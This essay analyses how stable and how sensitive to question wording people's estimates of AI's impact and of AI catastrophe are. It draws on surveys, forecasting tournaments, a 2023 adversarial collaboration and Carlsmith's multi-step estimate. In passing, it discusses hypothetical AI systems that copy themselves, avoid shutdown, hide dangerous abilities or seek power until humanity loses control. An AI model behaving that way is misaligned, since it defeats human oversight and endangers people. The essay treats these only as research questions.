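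In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters completed both waves of the survey. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Among individuals, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% gave an answer more than a point higher, and 11% gave one more than a point lower.

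One point on this scale is a wide margin. A person whose expected level rose from 7 to 8 is among the 74% counted as stable, despite having come to see AI as comparable to electricity instead of credit cards. The scale's name also suggests that a one-point step is large, since earthquakes of magnitude 6 are about ten times as common as those of magnitude 7, as thezvi explains in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*.

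The one-point margin is also wide compared with the differences between groups. In the first wave, the public's average was 7.18, only 0.68 below the experts', so a panellist could move from one group's average to the other's and stay within the margin.

How well panellists kept their order relative to one another depends on how much their answers differed to begin with, which the announcement doesn't report. If individual changes follow a bell curve, their standard deviation must be about 0.9 points for 26% of them to exceed one point. If panellists' expected levels had a standard deviation of 0.63 points, 74% of people would stay within a point of their first answer even if their two answers were unrelated. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation between the two answers would be about 0.6, and with 1.5 points it would be about 0.8.

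The highest of these looks too high. In the eighth wave, the experts on average gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. With their average of 8.06, this implies a standard deviation of a little over one point. Part of that is each person's own uncertainty rather than disagreement between people. A correlation much above 0.7 therefore seems unlikely, though this is a rough calculation and the panel's data could settle the question.

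The averages changed much less than individual answers because most of the large changes cancelled. About 40 people raised their answers by more than a point and about 29 lowered theirs by more than a point. The experts' average rose by only 0.20, less than a quarter of the typical individual change. The share of experts who gave "technology of the century" the highest probability of any level also rose, from 38% to 53%. At least 15% of experts must therefore have changed which level they thought most likely, and the figure is higher if others moved away from that level.

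Some of these changes were probably reasonable responses to how much AI improved in those nine months, but others may have been noise. If LEAP asks the question a third time, Kiley and Vaisey's three-round test could help separate lasting changes from temporary ones.

It would still test how big people think AI's impact will be. The scale doesn't distinguish good effects from bad, so a technology of the epoch could end poverty or end humanity. A panellist who answered 8 both times could have gone from hopeful to fearful, and one who went from 8 to 10 may have become more optimistic.

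### How stable answers are on other subjects

Without a comparison, it's hard to judge whether a correlation of 0.4 or 0.6 is low. The closest match from another field may be people's estimates of their chance of living to a certain age. Like estimates of AI catastrophe, these concern a frightening event that may be decades away. But people have more to go on when estimating their own survival, including their health and how long their parents lived.

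de Bresser (2019), in *Measuring Subjective Survival Expectations*, compared two surveys of the same Dutch household panel, usually taken within a month of each other in 2011 and 2012. Both asked how likely people thought they were to reach ages such as 75 or 80. Rank correlations between the two answers ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, depending on the target age and the person's sex, and only about 20% of the answers were identical.

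One survey used a scale from 0 to 100 and the other a scale from 0 to 10, so this isn't a pure retest, and part of the difference is rounding. When de Bresser allowed for as much rounding as each answer could plausibly involve, 61–77% of the pairs were consistent. But that allowance is very generous. It treats 55% and 100% as consistent, because someone who says 100% may be rounding to the nearest hundred.

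If beliefs didn't change in those few weeks, a correlation of 0.6 means that the variance of the errors was about two-thirds the variance of the beliefs, which is a lot for a question about one's own life. The typical person probably couldn't answer more consistently about human extinction.

Noisy answers can still carry information. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Subjective Survival Expectations*, an earlier presentation of the work, de Bresser (2016) cites evidence that people revise their survival expectations after a parent dies. De Bresser also fitted a model to all of a person's survival answers at once, with a personal term that raises or lowers their chances at every age. These terms had a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9 between the two surveys, so people's general optimism or pessimism about their lifespan changed little even though their individual answers varied.

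People's answers about their attitudes to financial risk are no more stable than their answers about survival probabilities. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) examines a US survey in which 3,712 people reported in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. The correlation between the two rounds was 0.47, and 41% of people switched to another of the four possible answers. The financial crisis fell between the rounds, so some of the change in answers reflected a real change in attitudes. In a Berlin study that used a scale from 0 to 10, the correlation was 0.54, and a third of people changed their answer by at least two points.

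The share of people who repeat their answer depends on how many answers they can choose from, so it is hard to compare across these studies. In the US survey, 59% chose the same one of four answers both times, and at Harvard 61% chose the same one of seven bands. If Kestin and Soares had let people type any percentage, fewer would almost certainly have repeated their answer exactly.

People answer personality questionnaires more consistently. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) tests whether language models can imitate particular people, so it also measured how consistently those people answer. When 200 participants were surveyed twice, two weeks apart, the correlation between their first and second answers was 0.88 for the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, and 0.79 for six numerical questions from the General Social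 Survey.

| What people were asked | Time between answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five trait scores (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*) | Two weeks | 0.88 |
| Numerical General Social Survey questions (same source) | Two weeks | 0.79 |
| Probability of reaching a given age (de Bresser) | Usually under a month | 0.53–0.68 |
| Willingness to take financial risk (*Same Person, Different Advice*) | Two years | 0.47 |
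| Expected long-run impact of AI (estimated from Zhang and colleagues) | About three years | About 0.43 |

The correlation for AI's long-run impact is the lowest in the table, but it also covers the longest interval. It is close to the correlation for financial risk and does not suggest that researchers' views on AI are unusually unstable. Researchers may also agree with each other more than a cross-section of households does, which would lower the correlation even if they answered just as carefully.

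A single catastrophe estimate can fall short of the 0.88 for personality and still reflect something just as lasting. The trait scores combine 44 questions, and participants gave the same answer to any one of those questions only 58% of the time. Combining them averages out much of the error, as in de Bresser's model. A fairer comparison would ask people several catastrophe questions with different deadlines and degrees of severity, combine each person's answers into one score, and repeat the whole set a few weeks later.

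## Whether tournaments and debates move individual estimates

The Harvard audience listened to one argument for an evening. In 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had people with opposing views argue about AI catastrophe for months, and both times the two sides finished almost as far apart as they had started. An estimate that survives months of argument may reflect a settled disposition, or the person may have heard nothing new, and we can't tell which from the group results.

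### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and the others in nuclear weapons, disease, climate or existential risk in general. Participants worked on 59 questions in four stages. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage, superforecasters and experts argued with each other, and in the fourth, the teams read one another's written summaries.

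Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, says it gave prizes for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so on questions beyond 2030 participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who predicted these answers best scored highest. A sceptic could therefore earn money by understanding the experts' views without adopting them.

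The final medians on AI were far apart. In the table, "catastrophe" means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
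| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

These figures are the groups' final estimates from the end of October, so they don't show how individuals' estimates changed. Few participants changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One participant who went through the results thought the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters on AI had narrowed somewhat during the discussions, even though the superforecasters had become more sceptical. If so, the AI experts must have lowered their estimates more than the superforecasters did.

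Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion may have moved neither side because the participants were not ideal Bayesian reasoners but ordinary people with limited time, who looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. Someone who does this on a question about next year risks embarrassment when the answer arrives, but that risk is remote on a question about 2100, so little discourages the habit.

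Karger and colleagues support this with two findings about the people most worried about AI. Their forecasts were extreme for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The first finding is weak evidence of bias, because someone who expects the danger to begin when machines outperform people at nearly everything, perhaps in 2050, should give unremarkable forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100. The second is harder to explain without bias. But both findings concern only the worried group, so they don't explain why the sceptics were not persuaded either.

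In hindsight, neither side had a better record that might have led participants to defer to it. On 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk.

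A simpler explanation is that participants never properly considered the arguments. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suspects that many of them had barely encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction before. He doubts that even a smart person could absorb it in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and whom Alexander quotes, thought the discussion was spread too thinly. He said many of his fellow superforecasters thought recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

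### The 2023 collaboration

The institute designed its next project partly to test that objection. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%.

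For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups argued on a forum. Every fortnight, each person also had a video call with someone from the other side, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics also read a long series of essays making the case for concern, and most of them questioned outside experts in three seminars.

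The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that would keep the world economy or population very small for a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Yet in a survey at the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding seems unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement.

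Each of those changes in the median resulted from one person's revision. The middle concerned participant went from 25% to 20%, and the middle sceptic from 0.1% to 0.12%. If those two had kept their first answers, neither median would have changed, even with the other twenty participants' revisions.

Rosenberg and colleagues list the first and last forecasts of all 22 people. Six people had the same first and last forecast. Five of them were concerned participants, at 35%, 30%, 30%, 10% and 9%, and one was a sceptic, at 0.5%. The table shows the other sixteen.

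| Group | First | Last | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 65% | 55% | More weight on an AI takeover that leaves some humans alive |
| Concerned | 60% | 30% | Greater public awareness makes a slowdown more likely |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | People reacted to the risk more seriously than expected |
| Concerned | 22.9% | 17.5% | Our ancestors' effect on other human species looks less bleak |
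| Concerned | 21% | 18% | Regulation now looks fairly likely |
| Concerned | 4% | 2.4% | None |
| Sceptic | 3% | 2% | Up after discussing whether AIs would seek power; later down, as regulation may stall AI |
| Sceptic | 1.5% | 1% | Consistency with calculations for another question |
| Sceptic | 0.4% | 1.1% | The period when AI is overtaking humans looks dangerous |
| Sceptic | 0.2% | 0.1% | Had been rounding up out of caution |
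| Sceptic | 0.1% | 0.12% | AI's path is uncertain, and it may become too useful to restrict |
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 0.2% | Up after rethinking the definition and hearing AI developers' fears; later partly down |
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 0.02% | Down for no stated reason; later up, because most people were higher |
| Sceptic | 0.05% | 0.07% | 77 years is a long time |
| Sceptic | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | Expected to raise the estimate later anyway |
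| Sceptic | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | Typing error in the first forecast |

The concerned participants moved much further than the sceptics in percentage points, but less in odds. Excluding the typing error, the typical sceptic's odds changed by a factor of about 1.7, compared with 1.2 for the typical concerned participant. The sceptics' median barely changed because five of them raised their estimates and four lowered theirs.

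Within each group, people mostly kept the same rank order. The rank correlation between their first and last answers, calculated from the published forecasts, is about 0.97 in the concerned group and 0.91 among the sceptics. These may be the closest figures to a test-retest correlation for a catastrophe estimate, but they aren't directly comparable with the 0.43 for researchers' views of AI's long-run impact.

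Each group had only eleven members, and they gave their answers weeks apart rather than years. Participants also seem to have edited a forecast they could still see, whereas people in a proper retest answer afresh. Pooling both groups gives a correlation of 0.98, but this is very weak evidence of stability because the institute chose people whose estimates were far apart.

Few of the reasons in the table are arguments from the other side. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the public and political reaction to AI in the months after GPT-4 appeared. The participant who went from 65% to 55% may not have become less worried, because they moved those 10 points to an AI takeover that doesn't wipe out humanity, which the question didn't cover.

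Some of the very low estimates look constructed. The sceptic who began at 0.000001% saw a 50% chance of changing that estimate within seven years, almost certainly upwards. A coherent forecaster can't expect their own estimate to rise on average, so the sceptic raised it tenfold. They later raised it tenfold again, this time "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

Still, the estimates weren't arbitrary. Participants also estimated how likely each possible crux was (an event, mostly before 2030, that might change their minds) and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped only 13 of the 647 sets of answers as contradictory or implausible, although they had first asked people to fix any contradictions.

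### How much of the movement at Harvard was noise

Kestin and Soares had no control group, such as a similar audience that answered the same questions before and after a talk on something else. Some of the 29 people who chose a higher band after the event might have done so anyway.

We can use the six people who chose a lower band to estimate roughly how many upward moves were noise. If all six downward moves were noise, and noise moves people up as often as down, then about six of the upward moves were noise too. That leaves 23 people, or roughly a quarter of the matched audience, whose estimates the event raised.

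That figure could be too high or too low. One of Kestin's counterarguments was that language models learn from human writing and so may be better placed to understand human values. Some of the six may have found this convincing, in which case there was less noise than the figure suggests. But the talk could also have hidden noise by keeping some people from drifting down a band.

Noise can't explain much of the change among people who had heard only a little about the subject. All nine who changed their estimates raised them, and the chance of that would be 1 in 512 if each change were equally likely to go up or down.

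The event may also have changed how confident people were, even when their estimates stayed in the same band. The share of people who were very or completely confident in their answer rose from 17% to 28%, and Kestin and Soares report that confidence also rose among people whose estimates stayed the same.

The newcomers at Harvard changed their estimates after an hour, while superforecasters who were probably also new to the subject held to theirs for months in 2022. Evidently, people don't accept an argument just because it is new to them. The Harvard audience had chosen to come and hear the case, and many were already worried. The superforecasters had signed up to forecast, and they heard from critics of the case as well as its advocates.

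### Why a reasonable person might not move

People whose estimates follow the evidence have no reason to change them when they hear familiar arguments. The concerned participants in 2023 were mostly professionals who had presumably heard the standard objections many times, and the sceptics had already taken part in the tournament. The lack of movement in both groups therefore fits the view that estimates follow evidence as well as the view that they reflect disposition.

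But the participants did learn that capable people had studied the same arguments and still disagreed. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners who start from the same probabilities must agree once their current estimates are common knowledge between them. A reader replying to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 project makes a related point against the concerned side. He thinks that if a long argument fails to move a group of smart people with good forecasting records, its supporters should take that as a strong sign that the argument isn't good enough.

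Some people do change their estimates just because other people's differ. One sceptic in the table doubled an estimate because most of the others were higher. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, found the sceptics' arguments poor but still lowered his estimate of the risk of AI extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25% after reading the tournament's results, which was as low as he felt he could honestly go.

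Aumann's theorem applies only to people who start from the same probabilities, and the two groups apparently didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future. Someone who distrusts that type of argument can hear many examples of it without changing their estimate.

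This distrust might be a lasting trait, and the institute wonders whether personality plays a part. The sceptics don't seem to be optimistic in general, though. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including the loss of half the population or widespread misery, the median sceptic put the risk at 30% and the median concerned participant at 40%. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

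A very low estimate also makes movement unlikely by simple arithmetic, since a coherent forecaster can't expect to go up or down on average. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone at 0.1% therefore can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of rising above 1%. By the same reasoning, that person's chance of ever reaching 25% is at most 0.4%, whereas someone at 25% could allow a chance of up to about 76% of falling to 1%. So two quiet months tell us next to nothing about whether a sceptic is open to persuasion, and somewhat more about the concerned group. (The arithmetic doesn't show that 0.1% was a sensible place to start.)

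People may also keep the same estimates because they are waiting for each other to change. For the sceptics, the most informative crux was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. For the concerned group, the second most informative was whether alignment researchers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. That is reasonable for each person, but if everyone waits for the others, the group's median could stay the same long after some members have begun to doubt it.

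Less rational motives can also keep people from changing their forecasts. Participants had defended their numbers in front of opponents for weeks, so backing down may have been embarrassing, and leaving a forecast alone took no effort. Either motive could keep a person at a number they had first picked almost at random, so neither requires a settled disposition towards fear or calm.

A better test would be whether people revise their estimates after an event they had said would change their minds. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, the sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe would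 rise from 0.1% to 0.25% and the concerned group's from 22.9% to 30.5%.

Individual answers varied much more. If METR reported such abilities, one sceptic, whom the researchers call Gus, would raise their estimate from 0.5% to 5%. Ume, a concerned participant, would lower theirs from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous AI capable of these things would probably hide them, so one that showed them openly would probably be safe. The same finding could push two people in opposite directions, each for a stated reason. If METR does report such abilities and Gus still says 0.5%, that would be much stronger evidence of a fixed disposition than eight weeks of failed persuasion.

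## How much the estimate depends on how the question is asked

A researcher can also test an estimate by asking the same person the same question in another form, without waiting for news or arguments that might change it. If the person has one belief and reports it accurately, both forms should get the same answer. The researcher can ask both within a few minutes, so the belief has little time to change.

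When the answers do differ, it helps to split the difference into parts. In log-odds, a person's answer is

answer = belief + shift + reaction + error

A format's shift is its common effect on everyone's estimate, such as doubling all the odds. A person's reaction is how far their answer moves above or below that shift. Only reactions can change how people rank from lowest to highest estimate. Most studies give each format to a different, randomly chosen group. Comparing the groups' averages measures the shift well but gives almost no information about reactions, because nobody answered in both formats.

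### Percentages and "1 in X"

As part of the 2022 tournament project, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained what happened next in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

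The team went back to the same people and showed them about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance.

| Median answer | In percent | As "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100, any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
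| Human extinction by 2100, from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The median for AI fell by 13.3 on the log-odds scale, compared with a distance of 16.1 between Yann LeCun's 0.01% and Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%. But the ratio of the AI median to the median for total risk stayed roughly the same, at 40% in the first format and 50% in the second.

Part of the fall may come from how people perceive the two formats. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that people generally find "5%" less risky than the equivalent "1 in 20 people". To express the same amount of worry, someone would then have to give a smaller probability in the "1 in X" format. However, that research is about reading risks rather than estimating them, and it's hard to believe that perception alone could produce a 600,000-fold difference.

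The examples probably did more. The team later repeated the exercise without the lowest ones, and several people simply chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger thinks these people may have no feel for small probabilities, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, their belief didn't change at all. They thought "extremely unlikely" both times, and the list showed them what an extremely small number looks like. (It also makes them impossible to rank, since everyone who picks the lowest number gives the same answer.)

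A person's estimate, taken alone, can also suggest a more pessimistic outlook than the one they express. Karger recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely a person in the US is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess at least fourteenfold to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the roughly 1 in 50,000 that Karger gave as the answer. Nobody can look up the answer for extinction by AI, so we can't tell whether the college graduates' second answers were more accurate than their first.

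When Karger spoke in 2024, the team hadn't tried the exercise on superforecasters or experts. Grace and colleagues call the result an extreme example of a format effect, but think AI researchers' quantitative training might protect them from it. They also point out that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, and so seem unlikely to switch to radically lower ones. This second argument seems weaker to me, because a person can think about AI for years without comparing 5% with the chance of being struck by lightning.

 

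Practised forecasters can express tiny probabilities as percentages. One sceptic in the 2023 collaboration, for example, started at 0.000001%.

Researchers can test question formats on rare events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Karger described an experiment of this kind, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov. Early answers from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate estimates than others, though Karger wasn't sure the result would hold up.

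### A narrower event with a higher estimate

AI Impacts' three extinction questions differ by only a few words. The general version asks about "future AI advances" as the cause, the second asks about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third adds "within the next 100 years" to the general version. Grace and colleagues report these results:

| Wording | Year | People | Median | Mean |
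|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction; deliberate misuse is another. The second version therefore describes a narrower event, which can't be more likely than the general one, but its median was twice as high in both years. Given the means and standard deviations published for 2023, that year's gap of 3.2 points between such large groups would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. A more likely explanation is that the narrower wording gives respondents a plausible way AI could end humanity, when they may not think of many on their own.

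Each person saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The figures also suggest that the wording didn't affect everyone equally. If it had doubled everybody's odds, as the medians seem to imply, the mean should have risen by much more than three points. In the invented group of five at the start, doubling the odds raised a similar mean from 15.8% to 23.5%. Perhaps the wording moved a modest number of people from 5% to 10%, both popular round answers, and hardly affected those with high estimates.

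Portfolio reports that in the survey's 2024 round, the mean estimate was 18.3% for the general wording and 18.2% for all three wordings together. The other two wordings must therefore have averaged about 18%, though they could have differed widely from each other.

The survey allows one comparison of the same people's answers to different questions. Nearly everyone in 2023 also answered the five-outcome question about the long-run effects of human-level AI. The published respondent counts imply that at least 2,563 people answered both this question and one of the extinction questions. The mean was 9% for "extremely bad" and about 16.5% across the three extinction wordings. Because nearly the same people answered both, this means that a person's answer to the extinction question was about 7.5 percentage points higher on average.

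That's odd, because "extremely bad" covers extinction and possibly other disasters too. The five-outcome question assumes that human-level AI will exist, but this should raise the probability of disaster, if anything. Having to assign some probability to good outcomes may have kept some people from giving very high estimates. Both medians were around 5%, so most of the gap must come from the highest estimates.

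### Asking for a date or for a probability

Researchers have compared question formats more thoroughly for the arrival of powerful AI than for catastrophe. As in the 2016–2019 retest, some people get fixed years and estimate the probability of arrival by then, while others get fixed probabilities and estimate the years. Someone who says the chance will reach 50% in 20 years should also answer "50%" when asked how likely powerful AI is to arrive within 20 years.

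*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on AI Impacts' 2016 survey, calls the two formats logically equivalent except that they pick out different points on a person's curve. But the format affected respondents' answers to every forecasting question in the survey, and to those in the pilot studies.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that researchers who answered with years expected human-level AI in 57% less time than those who answered with probabilities. In a statistical model that also included respondents' backgrounds and the survey's other features, the format was the only significant predictor of how soon people expected it. In 2023, Grace and colleagues got 17 years from one format and 34 from the other. That gap is larger than the widely noticed 13-year drop in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023. The drop was still real, since even the 34-year forecast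 was shorter than the 2022 survey's combined forecast of 37 years.

Zhang and colleagues followed 49 researchers from 2016. In their first answers, those who gave probabilities had a median of 22% for the next 40 years, while those who gave years had a median of 47 years for a 50% chance. One person could believe both only if they thought the chance would rise to 22% over 40 years and then jump to 50% in the next seven. The discrepancy may arise because people take "50%" as a request for their best-guess date, whereas a question about the next 40 years lets them express their doubts with a low number. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

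Asking about timing in one format or the other could change any catastrophe estimate with a deadline that is asked for just afterward. For example, someone in 2023 might see a 20% chance that human-level machines would cause a catastrophe soon after they arrive. That person's estimate for a catastrophe by 2050 should be below 10% if they expect the machines in 34 years, and above 10% if they expect them in 17 years.

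People can also fail to react to wording that should matter. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out that Zhang and colleagues changed the definition of the machines they asked about. The 2016 definition covered every task, while in 2019 the machines only had to beat the median paid human at over 90% of economically relevant tasks. The 2019 milestone is easier, but the forecast date was 2060, two years later than in 2016. The researchers surveyed may have ignored the definition, or they may have become more cautious over those three years, which cancelled its effect. The forecast of the recontacted group, which was given the old definition, moved to 2076. That fits the second explanation, but the group was small.

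### One estimate or a chain of steps

A person can state a catastrophe estimate directly or build it from steps, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did in a well-known report. The steps might be that powerful AI arrives, that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend, that nobody stops it, and so on. The estimate is then

P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × …

If someone estimates the risk of catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of six steps that must all happen, giving each step 80% produces an estimate of 26%. At 70% each, the estimate is 12%, and at 60% it is only 5%. Small changes to the steps therefore have a large effect on the result. With ten steps, someone who never goes above 90% for anything uncertain can't get an estimate above 35%, however worried they are.

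The estimate also depends on which outcome the person breaks down into steps. If someone thinks survival needs six things to go right and cautiously gives each an 80% chance, survival comes out at 26% and catastrophe at 74%. If they had instead listed six things that must all happen for a catastrophe, and given each 80%, their estimate of catastrophe would have been 26%.

Other differences come from mistakes in the multiplication. If two steps each have a 50% chance but the second rises to 90% once the first has happened, the chance of both is 45%. A person who forgets this and multiplies 50% by 50% gets 25%. A chain also covers only one route to disaster, whereas a direct estimate can include routes that the person hasn't worked out. But a direct estimate may mostly reflect how vivid the disaster seems.

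Breaking an estimate into steps can show where people disagree. Rodriguez and Harris report that in the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. If catastrophe requires such AI, dividing each group's final median estimate of catastrophe by these figures gives the risk once such AI exists, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Essentially all of the disagreement was therefore about what happens once powerful AI exists, or about how soon before 2100 it would arrive.

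Multiplying probabilities across a chain of steps can also magnify a mild pessimism that affects every step. Someone who gives 60% to each of six steps and someone who gives 80% differ by only 20 points on any one question, but their final estimates differ by a factor of 5.6. The final estimate could even be more repeatable than the individual answers, because chance errors partly cancel across steps while the effect of pessimism adds up. In the simplest case, where people differ only in their general pessimism and each step has a test-retest correlation of 0.5, the logarithm of the final estimate has a test-retest correlation of 0.86.

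Of AI Impacts' questions, two about automation come closest to measuring how going through a question piece by piece affects the answer. One asks when machines will do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and the other asks about every *occupation*. Before answering the second, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. In 2024, according to Portfolio, the years were 2042 and 2098.

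Since occupations consist largely of tasks, the dates people give for the two should be close. Grace and colleagues think that going through particular jobs may have changed people's overall expectations, but they can't rule out other causes. For example, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and some people may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations.

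### Asking the same person both ways

Each person in the survey of college graduates answered in both percentages and odds, so a correlation between the two sets of answers would show whether the people who gave the highest percentages also gave the highest odds. Karger gave only the medians. Even with the correlation, it would be hard to separate the effect of the format from the effect of having already thought about the question, because everyone answered in percentages first.

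Surveys of AI researchers have mostly avoided the comparison on purpose. To prevent confusion, Grace and colleagues used either the fixed-years or the fixed-probabilities format throughout for each person. Zhang and colleagues matched people who had received the same format in 2016 and 2019. That is the right choice for measuring change over time, but their panel can't show how the same person responds to both formats.

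A study designed for this purpose would randomly assign people to four groups. Two groups would answer twice in the same format, one in percentages and the other in odds. The other two would switch formats, in opposite orders. The event, deadline and examples would stay the same, and a few weeks would pass between answers so that people couldn't easily convert a number they remembered.

The groups that don't switch are necessary because answers vary even when the format doesn't. If r₁₂ is the correlation between formats, and r₁₁ and r₂₂ are the test-retest correlations within each, then

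corrected correlation = r₁₂ / √(r₁₁ × r₂₂)

Suppose people's answers in two formats correlate at 0.5. If the retest correlation for each format is 0.6, the correlation corrected for retest unreliability is 0.83, so changing the format reorders people only moderately. If each retest correlation is 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.56, and the format matters a great deal. The two Dutch surveys of survival expectations used different scales and lacked retest correlations, so we can't tell how much of the inconsistency in people's answers came from the change of scale.

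The study would need several hundred people in each group. With 100 per group, if the observed correlation is 0.6, the true one could plausibly be from about 0.46 to 0.71. With 400, the range narrows to about 0.53 to 0.66. AI Impacts got answers from more than 1,500 researchers in both 2023 and 2024. Another survey of that size, with one added question, could serve as the first half of the study, but AI Impacts would have to contact the same people again for the second half.

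## Public revisions by named people

Interviewers often ask well-known people in AI to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and some of those people publish a new figure when they change their minds. These statements can be years apart and often include reasons, which surveys rarely collect. But the people choose when to speak and which question to answer.

### Joe Carlsmith: from about 5% to over 10%

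In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. He uses "existential catastrophe" for an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so some people could survive one. He multiplied the probabilities of six steps to get his estimate. The last column of the table is an invented example with slightly higher probabilities.

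| Step | Carlsmith, April 2021 | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Building powerful AI that plans and understands power becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 92% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 46% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% |
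| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 46% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All six | about 5% | about 10% |

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%. Both estimates were for the same event and deadline, so they are among the easiest public pairs to compare. In the note he gave no reason for the change and no new probabilities for the steps. The invented column shows that increases of 6 to 12 points on five of the steps would have been enough to raise his estimate that much, and none of them would look dramatic alone. The note came half a year before ChatGPT, so excitement about ChatGPT can't explain the change.

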